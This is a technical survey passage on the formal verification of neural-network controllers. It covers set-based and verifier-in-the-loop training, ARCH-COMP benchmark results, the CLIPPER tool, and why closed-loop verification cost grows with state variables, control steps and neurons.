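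The method needed only 55 updates on the oscillator, but each took about 86 s on a laptop, so training a network with two neurons and nine weights took about 79 minutes. Tighter verifier settings reduced the number of updates to about 40 but raised the time per update to 115 s, so the total hardly changed.

The cruise control comparison also varies both the training method and the type of controller. With the verifier in the loop, Wang and colleagues trained a linear controller with two weights. DDPG failed to learn a linear controller, so they used it to train a network with ten neurons, which is harder to verify. The "unknown" result for DDPG may therefore come partly from the type of controller.

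The method failed when they tried to train a network for the same cruise control task over 75 steps. The car has to brake and then accelerate, which requires a controller that responds steeply to changes in the state. Their verifier's error grows with this steepness, and changing the weights may then not change the computed set. They instead used a network for the first six steps to avoid a collision and a linear controller for the next 50 to reach the goal.

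### Differentiating through the bounds

Linear bound propagation avoids the repeated runs. It consists of additions, multiplications and choices that depend on signs, so the software that differentiates a network can also differentiate its bounds and compute the effect of every weight in one backward pass.

In each iteration, Chaudhury and colleagues bound the loop step by step with CROWN, compute the loss from the boxes, and update the weights. The loss requires no simulator reward or example trajectories. They initialise the network with small random weights, which helps keep the first sets narrow because commands close to zero add little width.

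On an oscillator from the 2021 work, their method trained a controller in 44.5 s, while numerical gradients took 187.6 s. Numerical gradients also worked on cruise control but performed poorly on the first section's wheeled-vehicle task, even with a linear controller plus a constant. The network that solved this task had three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons and trained for 20,000 iterations.

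To isolate the effect of the volume term, Chaudhury and colleagues trained the vehicle's controller once with a weight of 4 on volume and once with 0.05. The two controllers behaved almost identically in sampled runs, but CROWN's boxes were much tighter for the one trained with the larger weight, which made the proof easier. The comparison covers only one pair of controllers, not repeated training runs.

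With the invariance term, the algorithm found a box at step 22 that the vehicle never leaves. The goal was a square with side length 1 around (12, 0), but the box extends from 8.4 to 13.9 horizontally. The proof therefore shows that the vehicle stays near the goal forever, but not that it stays inside the goal.

The largest test used a quadrotor model with six variables, three for position and three for velocity. The model includes drag and weak coupling between the axes, but leaves out the tilting and rotation that make a real quadrotor hard to analyse. After 3,000 iterations, the computed reachable sets stayed clear of both obstacles for 20 steps.

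Some newer tools have this kind of training built in. Li and colleagues note that the bounds in α,β-CROWN are fully differentiable. Sasaki and colleagues report the same of immrax, which can train networks for specific closed-loop guarantees. The tool builds its reachable set from a single trajectory, and differentiating that trajectory shows how the network's weights affect the set.

immrax's embedding system also allows a test for invariance without a rollout. A set is invariant if, on each of its faces, the state moves inwards or along the face. Take the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u with u = −θx and the interval [−1, 1]. At the upper end, the state moves at rate 1 − θ, so the interval is invariant if θ is at least 1. The penalty max{0, 1 − θ} would train the controller towards this condition.

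Whether training can succeed depends on the shape of the set. Suppose the state consists of a position x and a velocity v, and the command u sets the acceleration. On the right-hand side of an upright box, any positive velocity carries the state out, whatever the command. No controller can make such a box invariant, so training with boxes would never reach zero loss. But under u = −2x − 3v, x + v and 2x + v both shrink towards zero, so the parallelogram in which both lie between −1 and 1 is invariant. immrax's polytope algorithm can use such slanted faces.

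### Retraining where the proof fails

A verifier can also show where in the state space a controller needs more training. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) train a network to steer a robot with a polygonal outline around obstacles. They first train it to imitate commands from safe trajectories, then cover the safe states with small box-shaped cells. For each cell, they use interval arithmetic to enclose the states reachable in one step. If this enclosure extends too far into the unsafe region, they split the cell and add the overlap to the loss. They repeat the splitting and training, merging cells where the extra detail is no longer needed.

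Splitting the safe set into cells can prove a controller safe without retraining, as the small controller with θ = 0.5 shows. Suppose the safe set is [−2, 2]. As a single cell, it leads to the computed set [−3, 3], which extends outside the safe set. Its halves, [−2, 0] and [0, 2], lead to [−2, 1] and [−1, 2], which both lie inside. This proves that the loop never leaves [−2, 2].

If the controller really leaves the safe set, splitting cells cannot produce a proof of safety, and the penalty has to change the weights. Cells far from the boundary need neither splitting nor a change in the weights, because even a loose bound shows that they are safe. Leaving those cells whole keeps the number of cells down, but a robot with two position variables and an angle may still need many, because halving the smallest permitted width allows up to eight times as many cells.

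If some cells still fail at the end, the remaining overlap bounds how far the robot can enter the unsafe region in one step from any state in the cells.

Checking one step at a time also keeps errors from growing over a long horizon. Li and colleagues describe a related approach that trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The controller must lower this function at every step. In the small loop, x² is such a function for any θ between 0 and 2, because each step multiplies it by (1 − θ)². One can add bounds on the decrease to the loss, or search for states where the function fails to decrease and train on those. Chaudhury and colleagues criticize the search because it isn't obvious which states to add, or how many.

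### Sets in reinforcement learning

The methods above need the plant's equations during training. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train with sets but don't need these equations in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They extend DDPG, which trains an actor and a critic network. The actor is the controller, and the critic predicts the total future reward for a command in a given state.

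At each step, they assume each measurement may be off by up to ε. They represent all possible measurements by a zonotope and pass it through the actor, which gives a set of possible commands. The plant receives only the central command, so the method does not compute reachable sets of the closed loop. It trains the network to respond similarly to similar measurements.

The critic can process sets too. If its output has centre c and width d, and the ordinary training target is y, its loss is

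½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln d,

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, halving a width of 2 reduces the loss as much as halving a width of 0.2.

The usual reinforcement learning gradient moves the actor's central command towards a higher reward, while a second term shrinks the set. In Wendl and colleagues' method, this second term can penalise the width of the command set, the width of the critic's output, or a mixture of the two. Penalising only the width of the command set requires less computation, because the critic can stay an ordinary network.

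The command penalty favours weak control even when the bounds are exact. In the small example, measurements that differ by up to 2ε produce commands that differ by up to 2θε. This width is zero at θ = 0, so only the reward keeps the controller active. The penalty on the critic's output instead discourages variation that affects the predicted reward.

Wendl and colleagues evaluated the controllers by their verified performance, a lower bound on total reward, which CORA computes from reachable sets. They averaged the results over five training runs. The set-trained controllers could be verified with measurement errors up to nine times as large as the other methods allowed. Controllers trained on adversarial attacks, which search for the worst measurement error, did well against the attack they had trained on, but their verified performance was no better than that of ordinarily trained controllers.

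The cost depends on whether the critic also uses sets. These are the times in seconds for ten rounds of training:

| Task | Standard | Gradient-based attack | Sets in actor only | Sets in actor and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical quadrotor | 1.58 | 1.98 | 2.77 | 7.92 |
| Pendulum | 1.82 | 2.02 | 2.87 | 7.66 |
| Navigation | 2.35 | 2.84 | 4.35 | 12.43 |

Training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as with the standard method when the actor used sets, and four to five times as long when both networks did. The second version also needs more memory, because it stores whole sets of commands for later reuse.

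The actor-only version gave the best verified performance under large measurement errors, but it could do worse than standard training when errors were small or absent. It made the vertical quadrotor move more slowly and reach the goal later, as expected from a penalty that favours weak responses. A mixture of the two penalties recovered some of the lost performance and was still much more robust than standard training.

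Wendl and colleagues also trained a controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. No available verifier could handle Hopper's dynamics, so they could only test the controller with random noise and attacks. Training with sets can therefore be used on systems that available verifiers can't handle, but it gives no guarantee for them.

### The navigation comparison

The 2026 competition's navigation task, described in the first section, directly tests whether this training helps verification. The organisers provide two controllers, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training. Each controller updates the robot's commands every 0.2 s. Sasaki and colleagues describe both as networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

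CORA verified the standard controller in 412 s and the set-trained one in 2.3 s, about 180 times as fast. For the standard controller, it had to split the start set repeatedly. Wendl and colleagues report similar times for CORA on this task and also tried three other tools:

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
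| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4.5 s |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 s |

The advantage extends beyond the tool used in training. Wendl and colleagues trained with zonotopes in CORA, but CROWN-Reach, which doesn't use zonotopes, was still six times as fast on the set-trained controller. The size of the advantage varies widely, partly because each tool has its own settings and way of splitting.

Comparing two networks is enough to show that controllers of the same size, on the same task, can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, so network size alone doesn't determine verification time. Measuring the average effect of set-based training would take many controllers of each kind, because reinforcement learning starts from random weights and explores at random. Another standard controller might have been much easier to verify, and another set-trained one harder.

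Two networks also can't show why the set-trained controller is easier to check. The set calculations may be the reason, or any method that makes the controller's output change less steeply with its input might work as well. Training a third group of controllers with a simple penalty on large weights would help distinguish these explanations.

### Easier to verify is not the same as safer

CORA proved that both navigation controllers meet the specification for the given start set and robot model, so by that standard they are equally safe. The 410 s difference between the two proofs does not measure how close either robot comes to the obstacle.

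The set-trained controller does have an advantage when measurements are inaccurate. Wendl and colleagues show trajectories in which small measurement errors make a standard controller hit the obstacle, while they could verify the set-trained one under such errors. That proof, not the shorter verification time, is the evidence that the set-trained controller does better on this harder specification.

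A controller can even be easier to verify and have a smaller safety margin. Suppose x must be at most 1.8 after three steps from [1, 2], and the verifier uses interval arithmetic:

| θ | True largest state | Computed upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 1.76 | Verified |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.88 | Unknown |

The verifier accepts the weaker controller, whose true margin is 0.34, but can't verify the stronger one, whose true margin is 1.55. Training with this verifier in the loop would therefore favour the weaker controller.

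Disturbances can also push the state further from zero under the weaker controller. If each step adds a disturbance of up to 0.05, a persistent push can eventually hold the state 0.5 away from zero when θ = 0.1, but only 0.1 away when θ = 0.5. If the specification leaves out the disturbance, this difference will not appear in the training loss or the final proof.

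## How large are the systems that can be verified today?

The navigation robot has four state variables, and each of its controllers has 128 neurons. Loops of about this size are typical of what tools can verify today. The best evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition that set the navigation task.

### The competition

ARCH-COMP has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. Sasaki and colleagues describe four tools and 12 benchmark problems in their report on the 2026 edition. Some problems have several controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 instances in total. Each team uploads its tool to the same server, which has a 64-core processor and about a terabyte of memory. This makes running times comparable, although the programming language also affects them.

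The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers that analyse a network on its own can handle larger ones. The airplane controller has the most inputs (12) and outputs (six). The largest single network, for spacecraft docking, has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The plants have between two and 12 state variables, and most problems last between 10 and 50 control periods.

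These are selected results for the three tools that hold each command constant between samples:

| Problem | State variables | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Verified, 4.1 s | Verified, 0.6 s | Verified, 4.1 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | Verified, 9.0 s | Verified, 2.9 s | Verified, 66 s |
| Simple car | 4 | 50 | Verified, 8.0 s | Verified, 10.5 s | Verified, 7.1 s |
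| Double pendulum, looser limits | 4 | 20 | Unknown | Verified, 67 s | Verified, 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | Smaller start set only, 227 s | Unknown | No result |
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | Verified, 3.2 s | Verified, 2.9 s | Verified, 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Verified, 5.2 s | Verified, 3.2 s | Verified, 7.2 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Falsified, 6.8 s | Falsified, 6.1 s | Falsified, 1.9 s |
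| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s | Unknown |

The results for the fourth tool, immrax, cover only six instances and all assume continuous response. It was fast on some of them, taking 0.12 s for cruise control and 0.04 s for each of two other controllers for the cart.

At least one tool verified or falsified 21 of the 23 instances. The docking and CartPole problems remain unsolved, although both have only four state variables.

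### Why the number of state variables is a poor guide

The number of state variables alone does not determine how hard a system is to verify, since different tools struggle with different problems. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 s but could not verify the double pendulum, which has four variables. CROWN-Reach verified both, but took about 50 times as long on the quadrotor. JuliaReach verified the double pendulum but failed on the quadrotor.

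The airplane also has 12 state variables, and every tool in the table finished it within 7 s. Its controller violates the requirement, and JuliaReach found a violation within seven control periods by starting each variable at its highest initial value. Simulating one run takes little computation even with 12 variables, whereas a proof has to enclose every possible run.

**The quadrotor** must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, within a horizon of 5 s. Its three position and three velocity variables each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six variables start at zero. CROWN-Reach had to divide this set of starting states into 1,024 parts, which helps explain why it took about a hundred times as long as CORA.

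JuliaReach proved the requirement only when each of the six variables started between −0.004 and 0.004, a range 100 times narrower than the original. That proof took about 10 s and covered one trillionth (1/100⁶) of the original start set. Analysing the whole set in boxes of this size, one after another, would take about 300,000 years, though somewhat larger boxes might also work.

**The docking problem** has a plant with linear equations. A spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as the distance shrinks:

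speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Each of the two position coordinates starts between 70 and 106, and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28. At the nearest starting point, the speed limit is 0.403 and the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396, which leaves a margin of only 0.007. An enclosure that overestimates that speed by 2 per cent at the beginning of the run is therefore too loose to show that the limit is met.

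JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the velocity ranges, which raises the smallest initial margin to 0.205, about 28 times its original value. The speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the competition, can't fully explain the difficulty. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to it, but they also report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", and the tool computes that set before checking the requirement. Since the plant is linear, the set is probably loose because of the network's 512 neurons and the repeated feedback.

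In **CartPole**, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero. Between 8 s and 10 s, the position, angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The controller acts every 0.02 s, so a proof must cover 500 control periods, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency makes the computed sets too loose.

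CORA's results table lists CartPole as verified, but with an asterisk because the proof covers only 40 per cent of each starting range. CartPole has four variables, so the proof covers 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent, of the original start set's volume.

The easier problems show how much difficulty depends on the starting set and the equations. Attitude control has six state variables and a network with 192 neurons, but each starting range is only 0.01 wide, compared with 0.3 in the double pendulum. Cruise control has a starting range of 20 for the lead car's position, but its plant is almost linear, with air drag as the only nonlinear term.

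### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2026 competition used the same problems and the same kind of server as the year before, so the results are directly comparable. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2025 results for the four tools from 2026 and a fifth, NNV. Sasaki and colleagues call the set of solved instances "essentially unchanged", and all 68 verdicts in the four returning tools' tables are the same in both years.

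NNV's absence in 2026 did not reduce the number of solved instances. Other tools had also solved all 15 instances that NNV solved in 2025, usually much faster. For the single pendulum, NNV divided the start set into 1,400 parts and took 99 s.

The largest changes in speed came from JuliaReach:

| Problem | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, looser limits | 2,399 s | 825 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 232 s | 66 s |
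| Simple car | 16.3 s | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 11.1 s | 4.1 s |
| Attitude control | 5.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, set-trained controller | 5.2 s | 7.6 s |

JuliaReach's developers had rewritten its Taylor model software, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. Some of the improvement therefore recovers lost speed. The new version did not prove anything that the old one couldn't, and it was slower on two of the problems in the table.

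### CLIPPER

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that solved discrete-time versions of many of these problems. CLIPPER applies branch and bound to the plant and the controller together. It represents the whole run as one computation graph and passes linear bounds through it.

CLIPPER can bound a whole expression in the plant's equations, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, without breaking it into elementary operations. It computes lower and upper values for the expression at the points of a grid, chosen so that linear interpolation gives one surface below the true function and one above it. It then replaces each surface with a single linear function.

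Take x² on [0, 2] with grid points 0, 1 and 2. The upper values are 0, 1 and 4, and the lower values are −0.25, 0.75 and 3.75. For any chosen slope, CLIPPER raises the upper line until it lies on or above all the upper values and lowers the lower line until it lies on or below all the lower values. With slope 2, this gives

2x − 1.25 ≤ x² ≤ 2x.

Every slope gives valid bounds, so CLIPPER can optimise the slopes as α,β-CROWN does. If it splits the interval at 1, it can use slope 1 on the left and slope 3 on the right. The gap between the lines then shrinks from 1.25 to 0.25.

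When the bounds don't settle the requirement, CLIPPER has three options:

- It can split the start set.
- It can split the set of states at a later step, then recompute the bounds from each part onwards.
- It can split a neuron into its two cases.

It calculates how strongly the final bound depends on each state variable and neuron, then splits where the dependence is greatest.

CLIPPER gave tighter results when it could split sets at later steps as well as the start set. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the start set on the simple car and on attitude control, allowing 96 parts each time. The final sets were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume with later splitting, but the computation took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

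Bounding a whole expression at once is faster but less accurate than bounding its elementary operations separately. On the simple car, bounding the operations separately gave a set with less than a third of the volume after 15 steps, but took 88 s instead of 12 s.

#### Results in discrete time

CLIPPER analyses plants in discrete time, so Akinwande and colleagues approximated each differential equation with Euler's method, in which the next state is the current state plus the step length times the current rate of change. They tested 12 instances from nine of the competition's problems, leaving out CartPole, the double pendulum and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

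Three requirements that tools had proved for the original plants fail for the discrete-time ones, and the airplane's requirement fails in both versions. The table gives the time each tool needed to compute its reachable sets for these four instances, and to prove the requirement for the others. A dash means that the tool crashed or was too imprecise.

| Problem | Requirement | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
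|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Holds | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 10.0 s | – | 12.0 s |
| Cart, ReLU controller | Holds | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 6.1 s | – | 562 s |
| Simple car | Holds | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | – | – | 3,941 s |
| Attitude control | Holds | 3.5 s | – | 20.0 s | 2.4 s | Unsupported |
| Navigation, standard controller | Holds | 865 s | 265 s | – | – | Unsupported |
| Navigation, set-trained controller | Holds | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | – | – | Unsupported |
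| Quadrotor | No violation found | – | – | – | – | Unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | No violation found | – | – | – | – | Unsupported |
| Cart, sigmoid controller | Fails | 0.3 s | 17.3 s | 12.7 s | 0.8 s | Unsupported |
| Cart, tanh controller | Fails | 0.1 s | 1.4 s | 8.1 s | 0.7 s | Unsupported |
| Single pendulum | Fails | 0.2 s | 0.7 s | 3.8 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Airplane | Fails | 14.6 s | – | 61.1 s | – | Unsupported |

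OvertPoly encodes the plant and controller as an optimisation problem with binary variables. This encoding works only for ReLU controllers and becomes too large for the airplane. OVERTVerify, an older tool of the same kind, solved the same four instances and took up to 4.5 hours.

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances and CORA solved eight. Four of the 12 have false requirements, and these count as solved if the tool produced its reachable sets. Of the eight requirements that they say hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. No tool proved the other two, for the quadrotor and docking, so the evidence that these hold in discrete time is that sampling found no violation.

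The comparison also runs some tools outside their usual setting. In the competition, CORA verified the quadrotor and attitude control, and CROWN-Reach verified all eight requirements marked "holds" or "no violation found" except docking. In this comparison, CORA proved neither the quadrotor nor attitude control, and CROWN-Reach proved only attitude control. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to change its source code. They checked every tool's settings against its competition scripts, but they still had to run CORA on cruise control at a less precise setting because the original one crashed. The results therefore apply to discrete-time plants and can't show that CLIPPER would win the competition.

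CLIPPER encloses the states at each step in an axis-aligned box. Akinwande and colleagues call this its main limitation, because of the wrapping effect. They think it probably explains why CORA was faster on the simple car and both navigation controllers, where the reachable set rotates as the vehicle turns.

CLIPPER did not split a neuron in any of the 12 instances. Most of the looseness came from the plant rather than the networks. In the simple car's controller, only seven of the 500 neurons had an uncertain sign during the first pass. The experiments therefore support CLIPPER's handling of plants but don't test whether branching jointly over plant and neurons helps with larger controllers.

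Another experiment used a much larger network on a very small plant. Cai, Fan and Bak had studied an emergency braking system that sees an obstacle through a camera. Its state is only distance and speed, while one network generates the camera image and another computes the braking force from it. They divided the states into 10,000 cells, of which 3,868 remained undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe and left 2,752 undecided. One of its methods was a simple bound on the stopping distance that requires no analysis of the network.

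### What a suite chosen by tool authors can show

The developers of the competing tools help choose the problems and write the competition's report. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may benefit some tools more than others, and say that the aim is to show what tools exist rather than to rank them. The problems have stayed the same since 2024, which helps readers track progress but also gives developers time to adapt their tools to them.

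A proof is valid regardless of how the problem was chosen, so the quadrotor result shows that tools can verify some controllers for 12-variable plants. Tools reached verdicts on 21 of the 23 problems (91 per cent), but that rate can't be generalised to real control problems because the suite isn't a random sample of them. The suite also can't show how large a system tools can verify, since none of its problems has more than 12 state variables or a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and richer plants in future editions.

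The running times do not include the work of finding good settings. Developers choose the precision, and often the splits, for each problem. For the standard navigation controller, for example, CROWN-Reach's developers divided the two position ranges into 40 and 16 parts. An engineer with a new controller would have to find these settings and might give up on a problem that an expert could solve.

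Some verdicts also apply to an easier problem than the original. In the collision-avoidance problem, a set of nine networks advises a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot can respond to most advice with one of three accelerations, and the aircraft must stay safe whichever the pilot chooses. The tools instead check the system under a fixed rule for the pilot, either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

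CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the first rule and falsified the second at −22.5 ft/s, one of the four starting climb rates. The original requirement is therefore false at this climb rate, even though the tables also contain a "verified" for it. Both rules pass at −19.5 ft/s, but this does not prove the original requirement, because three choices at each of ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences and the two fixed rules cover only a few of them.

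The suite also tests only simple timed requirements, such as avoiding a region or staying within limits during a fixed window. None of the 12 problems has a requirement timed from an event, such as "restore the safe distance within 2 s", so the results are weak evidence of how well these tools would handle more complex STL formulas.

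## Why does the cost rise so fast, and what gets round it?

Proving a property of a closed loop can take hours, even with four state variables and a few hundred neurons. Some of this computation is inherent in the problem, so any exact method would need it. The rest comes from how current tools represent sets, and engineers can avoid part of it, usually by accepting a weaker guarantee.

### Exact answers about ReLU networks

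A ReLU neuron is linear on each side of its kink, so if we fix the side for every neuron, the whole network becomes linear. We can then quickly check whether some permitted input leads to a given set of outputs by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints. But the number of combinations to check doubles with each neuron whose input could fall on either side, so twenty such neurons give about a million.

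*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that this question is NP-complete, repairing gaps in an earlier proof. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time in every case. Here the proposed solution is a list of sides, and one linear program checks it.

The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if this condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Further neurons exclude inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.4. On the interval [0, 1], ReLU(0.5 − a) + ReLU(a − 0.5) equals 0.5 only at the two ends, so requiring the value 0.5 forces a to be 0 or 1. A verifier that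 could always decide quickly whether some input produces the required outputs could therefore also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded. In practice, only neurons whose inputs could be either positive or negative add combinations to check. CLIPPER's first pass over the simple car left seven such neurons out of the controller's 500, which gives at most 128 combinations.

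### More variables and more curvature

Cutting each of n axes into k parts makes kⁿ boxes. With ten parts per axis, that is 10,000 boxes for four state variables and a trillion for twelve. Branch and bound needs fewer because it cuts only where the bounds are inconclusive, but in the worst case it has to cut everywhere.

The plant's equations influence how small the boxes must be. On an interval of width w, two parallel lines that enclose x² are at least w²/4 apart, so halving the interval reduces the gap to a quarter. For 10x², the gap is ten times as large, so the intervals must be about 3.2 times narrower to get the same gap as for x². If six variables all enter the plant through such terms, a uniform grid needs 1,000 times as many boxes.

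Some functions can make a verifier fail before any splitting starts. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) tried to verify an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. Its equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, which goes to infinity at 90°. α,β-CROWN could not compute a finite bound for the next state because its first rough bound on the angle extended past 90°.

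The specification can also add computation. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN handles a formula that mixes "and" and "or" by rewriting it as a list of conditions that must all hold, each of which can be met by any one of several alternatives. Suppose a robot must be inside a square at at least one of ten steps. Being inside takes four inequalities, and each condition on the list contains one inequality from each step, so the full list has 4¹⁰ conditions, about a million. Writing the formula as a network of minimum and maximum operations avoids the list but adds neurons.

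### More control steps

If a tool encloses the states in a simple shape after each control period, any extra states the shape includes carry over to the next period. If the width grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, the rate found earlier for interval arithmetic, the small loop's computed set would be about 640 million times as wide after 50 steps.

Unrolling the steps avoids these intermediate shapes, but the number of combinations multiplies with each step. Sidrane and Tumova estimate that branch and bound on an unrolled loop takes time proportional to 2ⁿᵐ in the worst case, where n is the number of steps and m is the number of yes-or-no variables per step. With seven uncertain neurons per step, 50 steps would give 2³⁵⁰ combinations. The estimate applies to only this method, and they found typical cases much more manageable.

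Frequent control makes the first problem worse because each second contains more steps. Cai and colleagues show this with an emergency braking system that was later used to test CLIPPER. The method divides the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 m and 0.3 m/s. After each step, it marks every cell that the computed set touches and starts the next step from all the marked cells.

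A car that is 60 m from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 m/s covers at most 1.5 cm in one control period of 0.05 s. That is enough to touch the next cell, so the next step must allow for a car anywhere in that cell, up to 0.6 m closer. After 99 steps, or about 5 s, the marked cells reach the obstacle. The real car would need more than three minutes to get there, even if it never braked.

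This one-step method proved no cells safe. Unrolling two steps at a time proved 384 safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found violations in 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

Cai and colleagues then made the controller act less often, which made the system easier to verify. At 10 Hz instead of 20 Hz, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent, and at 5 Hz it fell to 3.5 per cent. Braking became slightly less safe, with the number of cells with simulated violations rising by 1.7 per cent at 10 Hz and 4.4 per cent at 5 Hz.

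### Why a network alone is easier

Verifiers are tested on much larger networks when there is no plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest for this task. Its benchmarks include vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. No controller in the closed-loop competition has more than a thousand neurons. Better software can't explain the difference, because the two competitions share tools, including α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, and CORA, which came sixth of 13.

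In a typical problem from the network contest, the verifier must check whether a small change to the pixels of one given image could alter its classification. Most neurons keep their sign under such a change. If the set contains only a single input, all signs are known and verification takes one run of the network. A closed-loop proof starts from a much wider set, such as every position within a 20 m range.

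Loose bounds are also good enough in the network contest, as long as they show that the correct class still gets the highest score. In a closed loop, the bounds on the command determine the set of states for the next step, so their looseness affects every later step.

Counting the controller's neurons once also understates the size of a closed loop. A 500-neuron controller that acts 50 times is equivalent to an unrolled network with 25,000 neurons and a copy of the plant after each of the 50 controller steps.

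### Checking many boxes in parallel

Graphics processors can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, according to Li and colleagues, who develop α,β-CROWN. In the network contest, each team chose from several equally priced machines, and the eight highest-ranked tools all ran on graphics processors. Those tools also use different algorithms, so the ranking doesn't show how much the hardware helped.

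Parallel computation keeps the proof sound and requires no change to the controller, but it helps less as the number of state variables grows. Suppose a processor handles 16,384 (2¹⁴) boxes at once. With two variables, that is enough to halve each axis seven times, into 128 parts. With 12 variables, it is enough to halve each axis once and only two of them a second time.

### Splitting a system into parts

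Some plants consist of groups of variables that barely affect one another. Sidrane and Tumova describe how a tool can analyse each group separately on a fine grid. With 12 variables and ten parts per axis, splitting the variables into three groups of four reduces the number of boxes from a trillion to 30,000.

The groups usually do interact a little, so the tool has to treat the influence of the other groups as a disturbance. This loses the relation between them. Take two variables that both start in [1, 2]:

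x' = 0.5x − cy and y' = 0.5y + cx.

The size of c measures how strongly they interact. These are the sets for x after two steps:

| c | True set | Separate analysis | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.04, 0.38] | [0.03, 0.39] | 6% |
| 0.4 | [−0.71, −0.22] | [−0.87, −0.06] | 65% |

Analysing parts of a system separately works well when they interact weakly but badly when they interact strongly. A neural network controller often creates strong interaction. If one network reads all the state variables, every command can depend on all of them, even when the plant alone could be split into separate parts.

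A task can also be split in time. Wang and colleagues chain several trained controllers so that a robot visits regions in order. They break the task into short reach-avoid problems and verify each one from the set in which the previous one ended, so each controller only has to learn one stage of the route. Errors still carry over from stage to stage, and the method covers only linear plants and tasks that the robot can complete in finite time. It also analyses a stage once for every sequence of earlier stages that leads to it, so the number of cases can grow quickly with the size of the task.

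### Replacing the camera

A controller that takes camera images as input is hard to verify for two reasons. First, even a small 32 by 32 greyscale image has 1,024 pixels, so halving the range of each pixel once would give 2¹⁰²⁴ boxes. Second, nobody has an exact mathematical description of the images the proof should cover. The image at a distance of 5 m from the car ahead varies with the weather, that car's appearance and other objects on the road.

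Cai and colleagues build on earlier work that replaces the camera with a generative network. Trained on images labelled with the state, this network produces an image from a state and a few extra numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. For the braking system, its inputs are the distance and four such numbers, each between −0.01 and 0.01. The controller still processes a whole image, but the generative network and controller together have only five inputs besides the speed in the plant's equations.

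In one version of the braking system, the combined network has 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the main component of transformers. With three unrolled steps, α,β-CROWN proved 5,707 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found violations in 3,517, and 7.8 per cent remained undecided.

The taxiing aircraft has a simpler network, which allowed an exact analysis of its neurons. Cai and colleagues divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the set of reachable cells repeatedly until it stopped changing. The aircraft can never leave this final set, so the result holds for unlimited time. The older method, which bounds the commands separately from the state, gave a final set of 661 cells. Keeping the relation between state and command reduced this to 383, and unrolling two steps to 240.

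These proofs cover only the images that the generative network can produce, so they do not guarantee safety with a real camera, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. A wider range for the extra numbers would cover more variation but also loosen the bounds. Each unrolled step also needs its own set of these numbers, because the surroundings can change between images.

### Certificates that need only one step

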